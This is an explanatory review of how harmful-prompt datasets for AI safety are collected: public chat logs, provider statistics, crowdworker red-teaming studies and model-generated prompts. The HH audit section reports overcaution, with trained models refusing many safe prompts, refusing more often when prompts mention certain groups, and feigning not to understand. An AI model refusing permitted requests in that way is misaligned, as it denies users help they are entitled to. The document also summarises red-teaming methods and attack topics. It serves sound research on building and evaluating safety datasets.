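Anyone can download *WildChat-4.8M*, which leaves out every conversation that OpenAI's classifier or Detoxify flagged. Researchers must request access to the version that includes the flagged conversations. A search for harmful prompts in the open version will therefore find only those that both classifiers missed. These prompts could be useful for testing a guard model on difficult cases, but researchers could learn very little from them about what users usually ask for.

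Zheng and colleagues tried to remove all conversations with personally identifiable information from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and Zhao and colleagues removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details from WildChat. Requests to track down or expose a private person usually contain such details, so many have probably disappeared from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and those in WildChat may be hard to recognise. The classifier also has no privacy label, so the small number of privacy requests in log-derived collections is weak evidence that users seldom make them.

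*sharetrawl*, a dataset last updated in September 2026, has 244,484 conversations from nine platforms. According to its description, public chat datasets trail live traffic by 6 to 12 months and often leave out harmful output. *sharetrawl* keeps harmful output, but like ShareGPT, it is still selective because it contains only conversations that users decided to share.

### What the companies' statistics show

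Provider logs come from a much broader group of users. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT messages by topic. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80%. According to the United Nations University's summary of the study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, games and role-play accounted for 0.4% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%.

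ChatGPT's share for games and role-play is a poor comparison for the share of WildChat user turns flagged as sexual, which is about 15 times as large. Most role-play isn't sexual, and a request for an erotic story could count as writing, one of ChatGPT's three largest topics. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also gives a much larger figure, 11% of use, for "expressing", a broader category that covers personal reflection, exploration and play.

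For *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic ran an automated analysis of about 4.5 million conversations from its free and Pro plans. Romantic or sexual role-play occurred in less than 0.1% of them, and companionship and all role-play combined made up less than 0.5%.

The figure is low partly because Anthropic first excluded conversations in which people asked for content such as stories or fictional dialogues. Requests for fiction made up about nine in ten sexually explicit English conversations in WildChat. Anthropic also counted role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages. It gives Claude's training, which discourages sexual role-play, as another reason for the low figure. People who want sexual role-play therefore have little reason to keep using Claude. Anthropic cautions that platforms built for role-play or companionship may show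 very different patterns.

Data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers and users access to hundreds of models, support that caution. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that role-play made up about 52% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) processed on the service by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Programming came second with 15–20%. Across all models on the service, 15.4% of role-play tokens were labelled "Adult". If the same share holds for open-weight models, adult role-play accounts for about 8% of their tokens.

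These shares are not comparable with OpenAI's, which count messages. Each request to a model usually includes the conversation so far, so a long role-play session adds its early text to the total each time the user sends a message. The labels are also rough. Google's text classifier assigned them from the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, in a sample of about 0.25% of traffic. Aubakirova and colleagues then counted everything labelled adult as role-play, along with role-playing games and some creative dialogue. Adult content is also not always harmful, because some services allow it.

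The OpenRouter data suggest that people take role-play to the models that allow it. Proprietary models handled roughly 70% of role-play tokens in May 2025 but 42% by late in the year, as users moved to open-weight models. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that looser content filters were one attraction. Lower prices and better models could also have contributed. If filters do matter, a free, anonymous website with a compliant model will collect far more sexual requests than the average chatbot, and a strict assistant will collect far fewer, so neither log would represent users in general.

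None of these statistics shows how harmful requests divide by type. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 messages on a service are sexual and break its rules. If only 2 others break the rules, sexual requests are 83% of the harmful messages, much as in WildChat. If 40 others do, sexual requests are 20% of the harmful messages, though they are just as rare in overall traffic. The low figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore good evidence that the public logs overstate how common sexual requests are in all traffic, but almost no evidence of whether the logs overstate their share of harmful requests. Finding out would require a provider to classify its harmful messages by type and publish the shares.

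### Rare and serious misuse

The companies' usage statistics also leave out many of the people most likely to misuse a chatbot. OpenAI's study is now a regular series called Signals. Its sample excludes accounts that OpenAI has banned or deactivated, deleted conversations, and users who opted out of having their messages used for training or who gave an age under 18, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*. These exclusions could affect the share of messages about fraud much more than the share about cooking, since anyone OpenAI catches and bans for fraud drops out of the sample. The latest update, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* from October 2026, covers messages up to September 2026 but omits business accounts and the company's coding tool, Codex, so requests to Codex for malware would not appear in it.

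Companies describe some of the accounts they ban in reports on misuse such as hacking, fraud and covert political campaigns. These reports are better evidence that such requests occur than the public logs are. But companies can report only what they detect, they choose which cases to publish, and they seldom say how many messages were involved. The reports can show which kinds of misuse a collection ought to include, but not in what proportions.

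Public logs are also so small that even a perfect classifier would find little of the rarest misuse in them. If one message in a million asked for serious help attacking a power grid, WildChat's first release, with 2.6 million turns, would contain two or three examples. ChatGPT, which handles more than 2.5 billion messages a day, would receive about 2,500 of them daily.

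## What crowdworkers write when paid to provoke a model

The crowd-written prompts in Anthropic's 2022 red-team dataset are stereotyped mainly because workers relied on stock ideas of wrongdoing. Prejudice is a common subject, but when researchers grouped the conversations by similarity, three times as many were about crime, drugs and other malicious acts as about prejudice. About 50 people wrote most of the attacks. They chose their own topics, earned more by working faster and were free to avoid anything they found upsetting.

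### How Anthropic collected its attacks

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 workers in the United States for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, supplied 307 of them, and the freelancing site Upwork supplied 17. Between November 2021 and June 2022, the workers produced 38,961 attacks, each a conversation in which a worker tried to get something harmful out of a language model.

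The researchers asked workers to make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" but did not define harm, so the workers had a lot of freedom. They were given a short list of example topics and asked to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per conversation. Before each attack, the worker typed a short description of the plan. The model then gave two answers to every message, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. Afterward, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

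Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, usually on five different topics. They could complete at least two sets an hour, which leaves six minutes or less for each conversation.

About 50 people, or 15% of the workers, wrote around 80% of the attacks. They wrote more than 600 each, while everyone else wrote fewer than 30 each. A few people's habits can therefore dominate a dataset even when a crowd is hired to write it. The requests for fiction in WildChat are similarly concentrated among a few users.

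Only 115 of the crowdworkers answered a survey about themselves. Of those, 82% were white, 64% had a degree and none reported being under 25. Because the data were anonymous, Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether people from different backgrounds wrote different attacks.

### What the attacks ask for

To find out what the attacks were about, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and choose up to two of 20 tags. The five most common tags were:

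- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse were less common. The tagged sample had 500 conversations with each of two models, although one had received almost six times as many attacks as the other, so the tags are only a rough guide to the whole dataset.

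Grouping the conversations by similarity gives a different ranking. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared a random sample of nearly 4,000 of Anthropic's attacks with three other collections, using embeddings to sort all the conversations into 20 clusters. Three clusters about crime, other malicious acts, and drugs or explosives contained 45% of the Anthropic conversations, and three about racism, gender bias and hatred of particular groups contained 15%. Another 16% fell into a cluster of creative writing and sexually explicit stories, so sexual content is not confined to chat logs.

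The two results differ partly because the methods count differently. A conversation can have several tags but belongs to only one cluster. The tags also divide crime among several headings, including violence, unethical behaviour and terrorism, so each ranks lower than crime would as a single heading. A weakness of the clusters is that they depend on the model's answers as well as the worker's messages. Prejudice is a large subject by either method, but the claim that crowdworkers write mostly about it is supported only by ranking the tags and ignoring how they divide crime.

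Ganguli and colleagues found no attack in which a worker asked for a harmful program, although Anthropic's models had been trained on some Python code. They also found no role-play attacks, which Anthropic's own staff had used successfully against one of the models. One cluster of 916 attacks (2.4% of the total) consisted of requests for personal information. Before publishing the dataset, the researchers removed every conversation in which a filter detected such information, so the public version probably understates how often workers asked for it.

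There is also evidence that the attacks varied. Ganguli and colleagues found small clusters of attacks about animal abuse and others that sought misinformation in subtle ways. Reviewers often used the tag "Other", which Ganguli and colleagues take as a sign that no fixed list of tags is likely to be complete. But reviewers may also have used the tag for messages that were not really harmful, which are common enough in a related Anthropic dataset to form their own cluster.

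An older dataset also has a lot of hate speech. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with Facebook's bots while trying to provoke unsafe replies. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset has 5,784 conversations. Annotators marked about 40% of its messages as offensive, and workers wrote two-thirds of those. Most of the workers' offensive messages were hate speech against groups, personal attacks, or milder offensive remarks without swearing.

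This only weakly confirms the pattern in Anthropic's data. Xu and colleagues sorted the messages by type of offensive language, so a polite request for help with a theft would not have clearly fit any of their categories. The bots were meant for engaging conversation, so workers had little reason to ask them for practical instructions. Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that their own attacks were more diverse than those Xu and colleagues collected, but they did not measure this, and they attributed the difference partly to having collected more attacks.

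### Why workers choose these subjects

Pay explains some of the repetition. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some workers reused a template that asked for an insult, changing only the group it targeted and the letter it began with. They point out that Mechanical Turk workers earn more if they finish tasks faster, but they don't report how many attacks came from templates, so the size of the effect is unknown. Each copy adds to the share of hate speech and insults, as with the similar template in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

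Content-moderation professionals had advised Anthropic to pay for time instead of output. Anthropic paid its reviewers this way, but not most of the people writing attacks. Weidinger and colleagues paid their attackers by time to remove any reason to rush. Their workers spent 1,614 hours on 8,360 conversations, or nearly 12 minutes each, about twice as long as Anthropic's workers spent. However, these conversations were also much longer, averaging 16 turns, so the extra time can't be attributed to pay alone.

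The examples that organisers show to workers can also narrow what they write. The best evidence comes from *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), which studied 14 crowdsourced datasets of ordinary language tests. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one simple pattern, such as the same opening words, and so did about 61% of what workers then wrote. In the Quoref dataset, 36% of the examples asked for a name, and the share rose to nearly 60% among the workers' own questions.

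Such a match could mean that the pattern suits the task, so Parmar and colleagues ran a small experiment with ten graduate students. One task was to write questions about how long events last. The pattern "how long" appeared in 68% of the questions students wrote after seeing examples, compared with 38% without examples, while the number of different patterns rose from four to ten. In a second task, the dominant pattern's share fell from 32% with examples to 8% without them.

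The participants in the experiment were graduate students writing harmless questions, and the examples were complete questions. Anthropic gave its workers a list of topics, which would probably influence what they wrote about more than how they worded it. Nobody has tested this, because every worker saw the list. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a few suggested topics could account for a noticeable part of a collection's most common subjects.

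More than a third of the questions from students who saw no examples still used "how long", presumably because it is the first phrase that comes to mind. People who have a few minutes to think of a crime probably also write the first thing they think of. Weidinger and colleagues argue that people with open instructions tend towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, and that their attacks reflect their own limited experience. They don't test this directly, but their argument fits the published examples from Anthropic's related dataset, which include robbing a bank or a petrol station, buying illegal drugs and finding a celebrity's home address. Someone who commits fraud for a living would probably ask about more mundane details.

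A few prolific workers can spread their own habits across a dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested how much this matters in three datasets of crowd-written questions and sentences. In one, OpenBookQA, a single worker had written 24% of the examples. A language model could often identify from the text alone which of the most productive workers had written an example. On OpenBookQA, a model's accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on examples by workers who were not in its training data than on a random test set of the same size.

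Geva and colleagues checked whether those workers had written harder questions. They took the most productive workers one at a time and moved a fraction of each worker's examples from the test set into the training set. Accuracy on the worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the datasets, so the main difficulty had been that the training set lacked examples of how these workers wrote. Accuracy changed little in the third dataset, which was far larger and had more workers.

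The same risk applies to Anthropic's attacks, since 50 people wrote most of them. A random split would put the same people in both the training and test halves, so a classifier may look better than it would on prompts from new writers. Each attack carries an anonymous worker number, so researchers can avoid this by putting each worker in only one half. Geva and colleagues used models that are now old, and Parmar and colleagues found that larger models were generally less sensitive to patterns copied from instructions, so the loss could be smaller with current models.

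Workers' limited expertise probably explains some of the gaps. Ganguli and colleagues think they might have received attacks involving code if they had recruited more specialists. They say they could also have told workers that such attacks were possible, but didn't want to discourage creativity. Some workers did ask for instructions for making bombs or drugs, but Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether these workers knew enough to judge the answers. A worker who can't tell whether an answer is correct is also unlikely to ask the follow-up questions that a chemist would ask.

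Personal risk tolerance is the most likely reason workers wrote little about the most disturbing subjects. To protect them, Anthropic encouraged workers to choose only topics they were comfortable with and did not require any particular one. Child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation, which many people would rather avoid, were all among the rarer tags. But the study had no comparison group that had to write about these subjects. Self-harm is also rare in the public chat logs, where nobody was choosing topics for a researcher, so avoidance may not be the whole explanation.

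This cause is harder to remove than the others. An organiser can easily change the pay or the examples, but to fill the gap in disturbing subjects, they have to ask someone to write about them.

### The audit of the Helpful and Harmless dataset

Another Anthropic dataset, Helpful and Harmless, has two parts. For the helpful part, workers asked a model for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful answer. Developers use these choices to train models towards the more helpful and less harmful answers. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) reports that developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models, and later datasets such as BeaverTails reuse its material.

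Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the provoking prompts into ten clusters, which they labelled racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs, and irrelevant. They conclude that the prompts cover a wide range of topics. However, the clustering method always produces as many groups as the researcher requests. The audit also doesn't give the size of each group, so the list shows which subjects are present but not how evenly the prompts are spread across them.

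The irrelevant prompts include questions about whether time only moves forwards and what noises dinosaurs made. Some workers seem to have considered talking about farts harmful, while others asked about bestiality and violent crimes. Anthropic had left harm undefined to get more varied material. The dataset has no severity labels, so a training program gives all these prompts equal weight.

Chehbouni and colleagues searched the helpful and harmless parts for 50 identity terms and found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more frequent in the helpful part. A model trained on both could learn to treat the mere mention of some groups as a sign of a harmful request.

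To test this, they trained three small language models on three versions of the dataset. The first version had only the helpful part, the second had everything, and the third left out every example whose prompt contained one of the 50 identity terms, which was only about 4% of the full training set. They then gave the models 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a test of whether models refuse too much.

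| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Without identity terms | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Without identity terms | 17.2% | 39.3% |
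| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Without identity terms | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the full dataset taught all three models to refuse many unsafe prompts, but also between 16% and 34% of the safe ones. Leaving out the identity terms made two of the models refuse fewer safe prompts, but it also made all three refuse fewer unsafe ones. Chehbouni and colleagues don't present the filtering as a straightforward improvement.

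A second test measured refusals for each group separately by inserting each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts about absurd forms of discrimination. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". After training without the identity terms, refusals fell for almost every group. Since the prompts were otherwise identical, this is good evidence that the uneven mentions of groups in the training data caused at least part of the over-refusal.

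The preferred answers also cause needless refusals. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of them in the harmless part and judged 12% acceptable, meaning that the model declined or explained why the request was harmful. In 44% the model failed to give a useful answer, for example by saying that it did not understand, and another 44% were harmful but less so than the alternative. A model that imitates these answers will learn to say that it does not understand. The test counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, so some of the refusals in the table are apologies for not understanding the question.

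The three models were small and old even in 2024. Chehbouni and colleagues chose them because they had not been through extensive safety training, which makes the effect of the dataset easier to see. The exact rates are weak evidence about current chatbots, whose developers combine many sources of training data.

### Whether organisers can widen the coverage

One way to broaden what workers write about is to assign topics. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) describes an early version, in which workers wrote offensive messages that a classifier would mistake for acceptable ones. Half of the time, they received a topic from a list of 1,365 that ranged from commuting to Gouda cheese. These topics could vary the context of an insult but would not lead workers to write other kinds of harmful messages.

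In a study at Google in January 2024, Weidinger and colleagues gave 225 workers much more detailed instructions. For each conversation, a program assigned a worker a random combination of three things: a rule for the model to break, a level of aggressiveness and a situation to act out, such as looking for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the program also named a group to target. The workers still chose their own topic or took a random suggestion.

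They compared the results with Anthropic's attacks, a public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023, and chatbot conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. The table combines their 20 clusters into broader subjects.

| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, malicious acts, drugs and explosives | 45% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
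| Racism, gender bias and hatred of groups | 15% | 7% | 51% | 6% |
| Creative writing and explicit stories | 16% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | 3% | 25% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Politics | 5% | 8% | 13% | 7% |
| Everything else | 11% | 45% | 12% | 71% |
| Effective number of clusters (of 20) | 10.7 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 11.4 |

Assigning subjects did not make the collection broader overall. The effective number of clusters was 9.8 for STAR and 10.7 for Anthropic, where workers chose freely. But assigning subjects did change which ones the attacks concentrated on. Weidinger and colleagues deliberately emphasised hate speech and stereotypes, and half of the conversations were about those subjects. They conclude that specific instructions give organisers more control without causing more clustering, which fits these figures fairly well.

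Within the area they targeted, the instructions spread the attacks evenly across combinations of race and gender, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the researchers could not recruit enough participants from those groups. An organiser who knows that a category is missing can therefore fill it by assigning it to workers. But workers with assigned categories have less freedom to explore, so they may find fewer harms that the organiser did not foresee.

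Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people write more effective attacks about groups they belong to. Members of the targeted group wrote half of these attacks and outsiders wrote the rest. Members got the model to break some rule in 41% of their conversations, compared with 35% for outsiders. They got it to break the rule they had been assigned in 26%, compared with 29% for outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers did not compare how varied the two sets of attacks were, so matching attackers to their own groups might still widen coverage even if it doesn't make attacks more successful.

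Matching had a clearer effect on labels. Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the gap was three points and could easily be chance. The paper's text gives a lower overall rate for outsiders than its tables do, and the tables are safer to rely on. How much hate speech a dataset appears to contain therefore depends partly on who labels it.

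Public contests can reach subjects that paid workers neglect. A quarter of the DEF CON conversations concerned passwords or personal and financial data, compared with 3% of Anthropic's. People at a hacker convention may be more inclined to look for secrets, though the contest's design could also have pushed them to do so. The contest has the highest effective number of clusters, but much of its spread comes from conversations with no obvious harmful content. Mathematics makes up 9% of the conversations, and another 18% are mostly questions about how the model was trained, followed by refusals.

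There is less evidence on experts. People who know a model well can find attacks that hundreds of crowdworkers miss, as Anthropic's staff did with role-play. Ganguli and colleagues also note that domain experts who tested the image generator DALL·E 2 reported problems with copyright and trademarks, a category absent from Anthropic's data. But people misuse image generators and chatbots in different ways, so expertise may not explain the difference. Weidinger and colleagues employed medical professionals and fact-checkers to judge conversations but not to write attacks. They warn that detailed assignments could hinder specialists and suggest offering the assignments as starting points instead.

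None of the three red-team collections matches the conversations that users flagged. Requests for advice and recommendations make up 30% of the flagged conversations and less than 1% of Anthropic's sample. Software and image analysis account for another 13% of the flagged conversations, but only one conversation in Anthropic's sample. Users could flag any behaviour they disliked, including a bad answer to an innocent question, so the flagged conversations are not a sample of misuse. But they show that people who set out to provoke a model overlook many ordinary situations in which it goes wrong.

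### When crowdworkers use language models

Newer crowd-written collections may include text from language models. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of research papers. They used keystroke records and a classifier that detects synthetic text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) puts the figure at around 30% for a similar task when workers had no instructions about using one.

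Chatbots are well suited to summarising, and Veselovsky and colleagues caution that the figure may not apply to other tasks. A worker who asks a chatbot for abusive messages may get a refusal, which would make the shortcut less attractive in red teaming. But both estimates date from 2023, and chatbots have become much more capable and widely used since then. Workers paid per conversation also earn more by spending less time on each, the same incentive that led Anthropic's workers to use templates.

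Anthropic finished collecting its attacks in June 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, so they probably contain little model-written text. For later collections, the label "crowd-written" is weaker evidence that people wrote the prompts themselves. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* found that summaries written with a model's help were of high quality but resembled one another. If the same is true of harmful prompts, a dataset maker could pay crowdworkers for human variety and get typical chatbot output.

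Asking workers not to use language models and making the models harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. But the summaries from workers who had been asked not to use a model contained fewer of the keywords that carry essential information. That loss may matter less for harmful prompts, because a clumsy message from a real person can be more useful than a polished one.

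## Why prompts written by a language model resemble one another

A dataset maker can tell a language model to write 10,000 harmful prompts, but many of them will probably be the same few requests in slightly different words. One cause is the way developers train chatbots, which favours typical answers over unusual ones. The dataset maker's own procedure also contributes. It usually has five steps: drawing up a list of harm categories, giving the model some example prompts, sampling new prompts, removing near-duplicates, and discarding prompts that don't seem harmful. (Researchers can also train a generator by rewarding it for successful attacks, which shapes its output in other ways.)

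### Categories and examples

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected 44,600 prompts for *PKU-SafeRLHF*, and language models wrote 77.6% of them. Alpaca3-70B, which the researchers made by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models, wrote 63.6% of all the prompts, and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored wrote 14.0%.

The researchers began with a list of 19 harm categories, including insults, privacy violations, human trafficking and animal abuse. They wrote safety guidelines and many example prompts for each category, and had the model generate prompts for each category separately. They also gave it definitions of three severity levels and asked for a prompt at each level. Minor harm is brief, and the victim recovers without outside help, while severe harm is widespread and lasting, and often affects whole groups. Some of the results were too short, so Alpaca3-70B then expanded them with context.

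This procedure fills categories that are nearly empty in the public chat logs and produces both mild and severe requests. However, the researchers set the proportions in advance, so the proportions can't be used to estimate how often people make such requests. The categories also overlap. In the labelled data, economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55, so a separate quota for each gives similar requests two shares of the collection.

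*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) points out that models often refuse to generate harmful prompts. A dataset maker may therefore have to use a model with little safety training, which is often an older or weaker one. If the model refuses some subjects more than others, the dataset may also contain fewer prompts on those subjects than planned.

Example prompts narrow the output further, because the model imitates them. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoRed* that harmful prompts made by rewriting seed prompts stayed close to the seeds in meaning, and so started from descriptions of imaginary people instead.

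Even one example sentence in the instructions can make a language model's outputs more alike. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write simulated interviews. A sample remark by a parent in the instructions reappeared in more than 25 of 60 outputs, although the instructions also set quotas for variety. Software that detected repeated phrases reduced them to below 10% of the final batch. This observation was made during development, not in a controlled experiment, but it resembles what happened when crowdworkers saw examples before writing test questions.

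### Why typical answers win

After training a language model on a huge amount of text, developers usually train it further on people's choices between pairs of answers (preference training). Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to prefer familiar text, so this further training makes the model's answers less varied.

In their analysis, the reward for an answer y is

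r(y) = u(y) + a ln p(y).

Here u(y) is how useful the answer really is, and p(y) is its probability under the base model, meaning the model before developers turn it into an assistant. The number a measures how much raters favour typical text. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and b sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this rule gives each answer a probability q(y) proportional to

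p(y) exp(r(y)/b).

Substituting the reward turns this into

p(y)^g exp(u(y)/b), where g = 1 + a/b.

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, so their new shares are proportional to p^g. With any preference for typical text, a is positive and g is greater than 1, which increases the share of the most common answer.

Suppose a base model asked for a harmful prompt about fraud writes about fake investments 50% of the time, stolen bank cards 30% and false insurance claims 20%. If all three are equally good answers and g is 2, each share is squared, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum, 0.38, gives new shares of about 66%, 24% and 11%. The effective number of topics drops from 2.8 to 2.3. If g were 5, the share of fake investments would be 92% and the effective number would be only 1.4.

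The algebra is correct, but its importance depends on the size of g. Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters favour typical text, using 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset. The answers in each pair responded to the same question and had the same correctness rating. If one answer was more typical by one standard deviation, the odds that raters found it more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time.

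These results are good evidence of a preference for typical text, but that preference isn't necessarily irrational, because typical answers may also be clearer, even when the pairs are matched on correctness. GPT-4 shows the preference too, since it supplied the judgements in one of the four other datasets.

The experiments also don't establish how large g is. Zhang and colleagues estimate a at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model, but they used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. If every text were 20 tokens long, an estimate of 0.57 would correspond to an a of about 0.03 in the formula. Then g would be 1.3, a mild effect, if b were 0.1, and almost 4 if b were 0.01.

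Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) also reduces variety. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tulu 3, an open family of models, write poems, and measured diversity as mean pairwise distance. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Each stage roughly halved it, but supervised fine-tuning caused the larger drop in percentage points. Some of the base model's variety may have come from not following the instructions, which would make the first drop less worrying.

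Other studies report different effects of supervised fine-tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's outputs too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, which could explain why the studies differ. The evidence that preference training reduces diversity is stronger, because it did so in both the Tulu experiment and the study cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*.

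Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers a chat format uses to separate the user's messages from the model's also make answers to open-ended requests more alike. The effect persisted at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely.

Raising the temperature may do little once a model strongly favours one option. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on choices where every option should have been equally likely, and the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some tasks, the log-probability gap between the favoured option and the alternative was above 14, which makes the favoured option more than a million times as likely. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the gap, but with a gap of 14 the favoured option would still be about 1,100 times as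 likely.

### How similar the answers are

The best-known measurements of this similarity come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had a mean similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with mean similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. If this also holds for harmful prompts, using several models to write them will add less variety than a dataset maker might hope.

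*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, so 0.8 looks more extreme than it is when compared with the similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated requests. Among the original answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs answering the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues now write that the comparison with unrelated answers only gives a sense of the scale.

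The correction matters for harmful prompts because any two requests about credit-card fraud will be fairly similar, whoever wrote them. High similarity within a category is therefore weak evidence of mode collapse unless it is compared with the similarity of human-written prompts from the same category. *Artificial Hivemind* has no human comparison either. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowdworkers but left it out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

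Newer models also repeated the same ideas. When 15 of them wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river, 18.4% a sculptor and 16.4% a pickpocket. The answers contained 37 different comparisons, with an effective number of 6.2, but much of that spread came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave just one, the effective number was 1.9. The models could produce unusual comparisons, but they seldom used one when giving a single metaphor. People also often compare time to a river, so this concentration might partly reflect human habits.

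### What duplicate removal and harm filters leave

A small test set from 2023 shows what the last two steps can remove. Its makers gave GPT-4 some examples and asked it for specific requests that a chatbot should not answer, covering a broad range of topics. They wanted at least half of the requests phrased as commands. Removing prompts that overlapped too much in wording left 338 of the original 500.

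They therefore discarded almost a third of the output as repetitive, even though they had asked for variety. Their threshold was strict, at 0.3 on a measure of shared words that gives more weight to rare ones. It may have removed some prompts that used the same words to ask for different things, and missed others that asked for the same thing in different words. Removing duplicates also can't add topics that the generator never produced.

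The makers then dropped every prompt that either GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered, which left 317. This suited their aim of collecting requests that models normally refuse, but it also favours overt requests. If a user asked for help with a review and mentioned only in passing that they had already posted two, a model would probably answer, so the filter would remove that prompt. The filter removed only 21 of the 338 prompts (6%), apparently because GPT-4 had already made nearly all of them overt.

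The instructions probably explain much of this. A model told to write a request about economic crime has one message to show that the request fits that category, and the easiest way is to name the crime. A real fraudster has no reason to name it and may prefer to hide it. If someone later checks whether the prompts fit their categories, that check will again favour prompts that name the crime. This explanation is inferred from how people build the datasets, since the studies did not compare generators with and without category names.

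Human labelling can have a similar effect. Rao and colleagues dropped items from their test set when no two of the three annotators agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the ambiguous cases that a guard model will face in use.

Some evidence suggests that a prompt's phrasing can make it sound harmful even when its subject is innocent. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the harmful terms in prompts with harmless ones and had safety experts check a sample. The experts judged 91% of the harmful prompts to be harmful, but only 65% of the supposedly harmless ones to be harmless. Softened or fictional versions often still seemed harmful to them. Some of these prompts could actually have been harmful in certain circumstances, so the 35% rejected does not measure the effect of phrasing alone.

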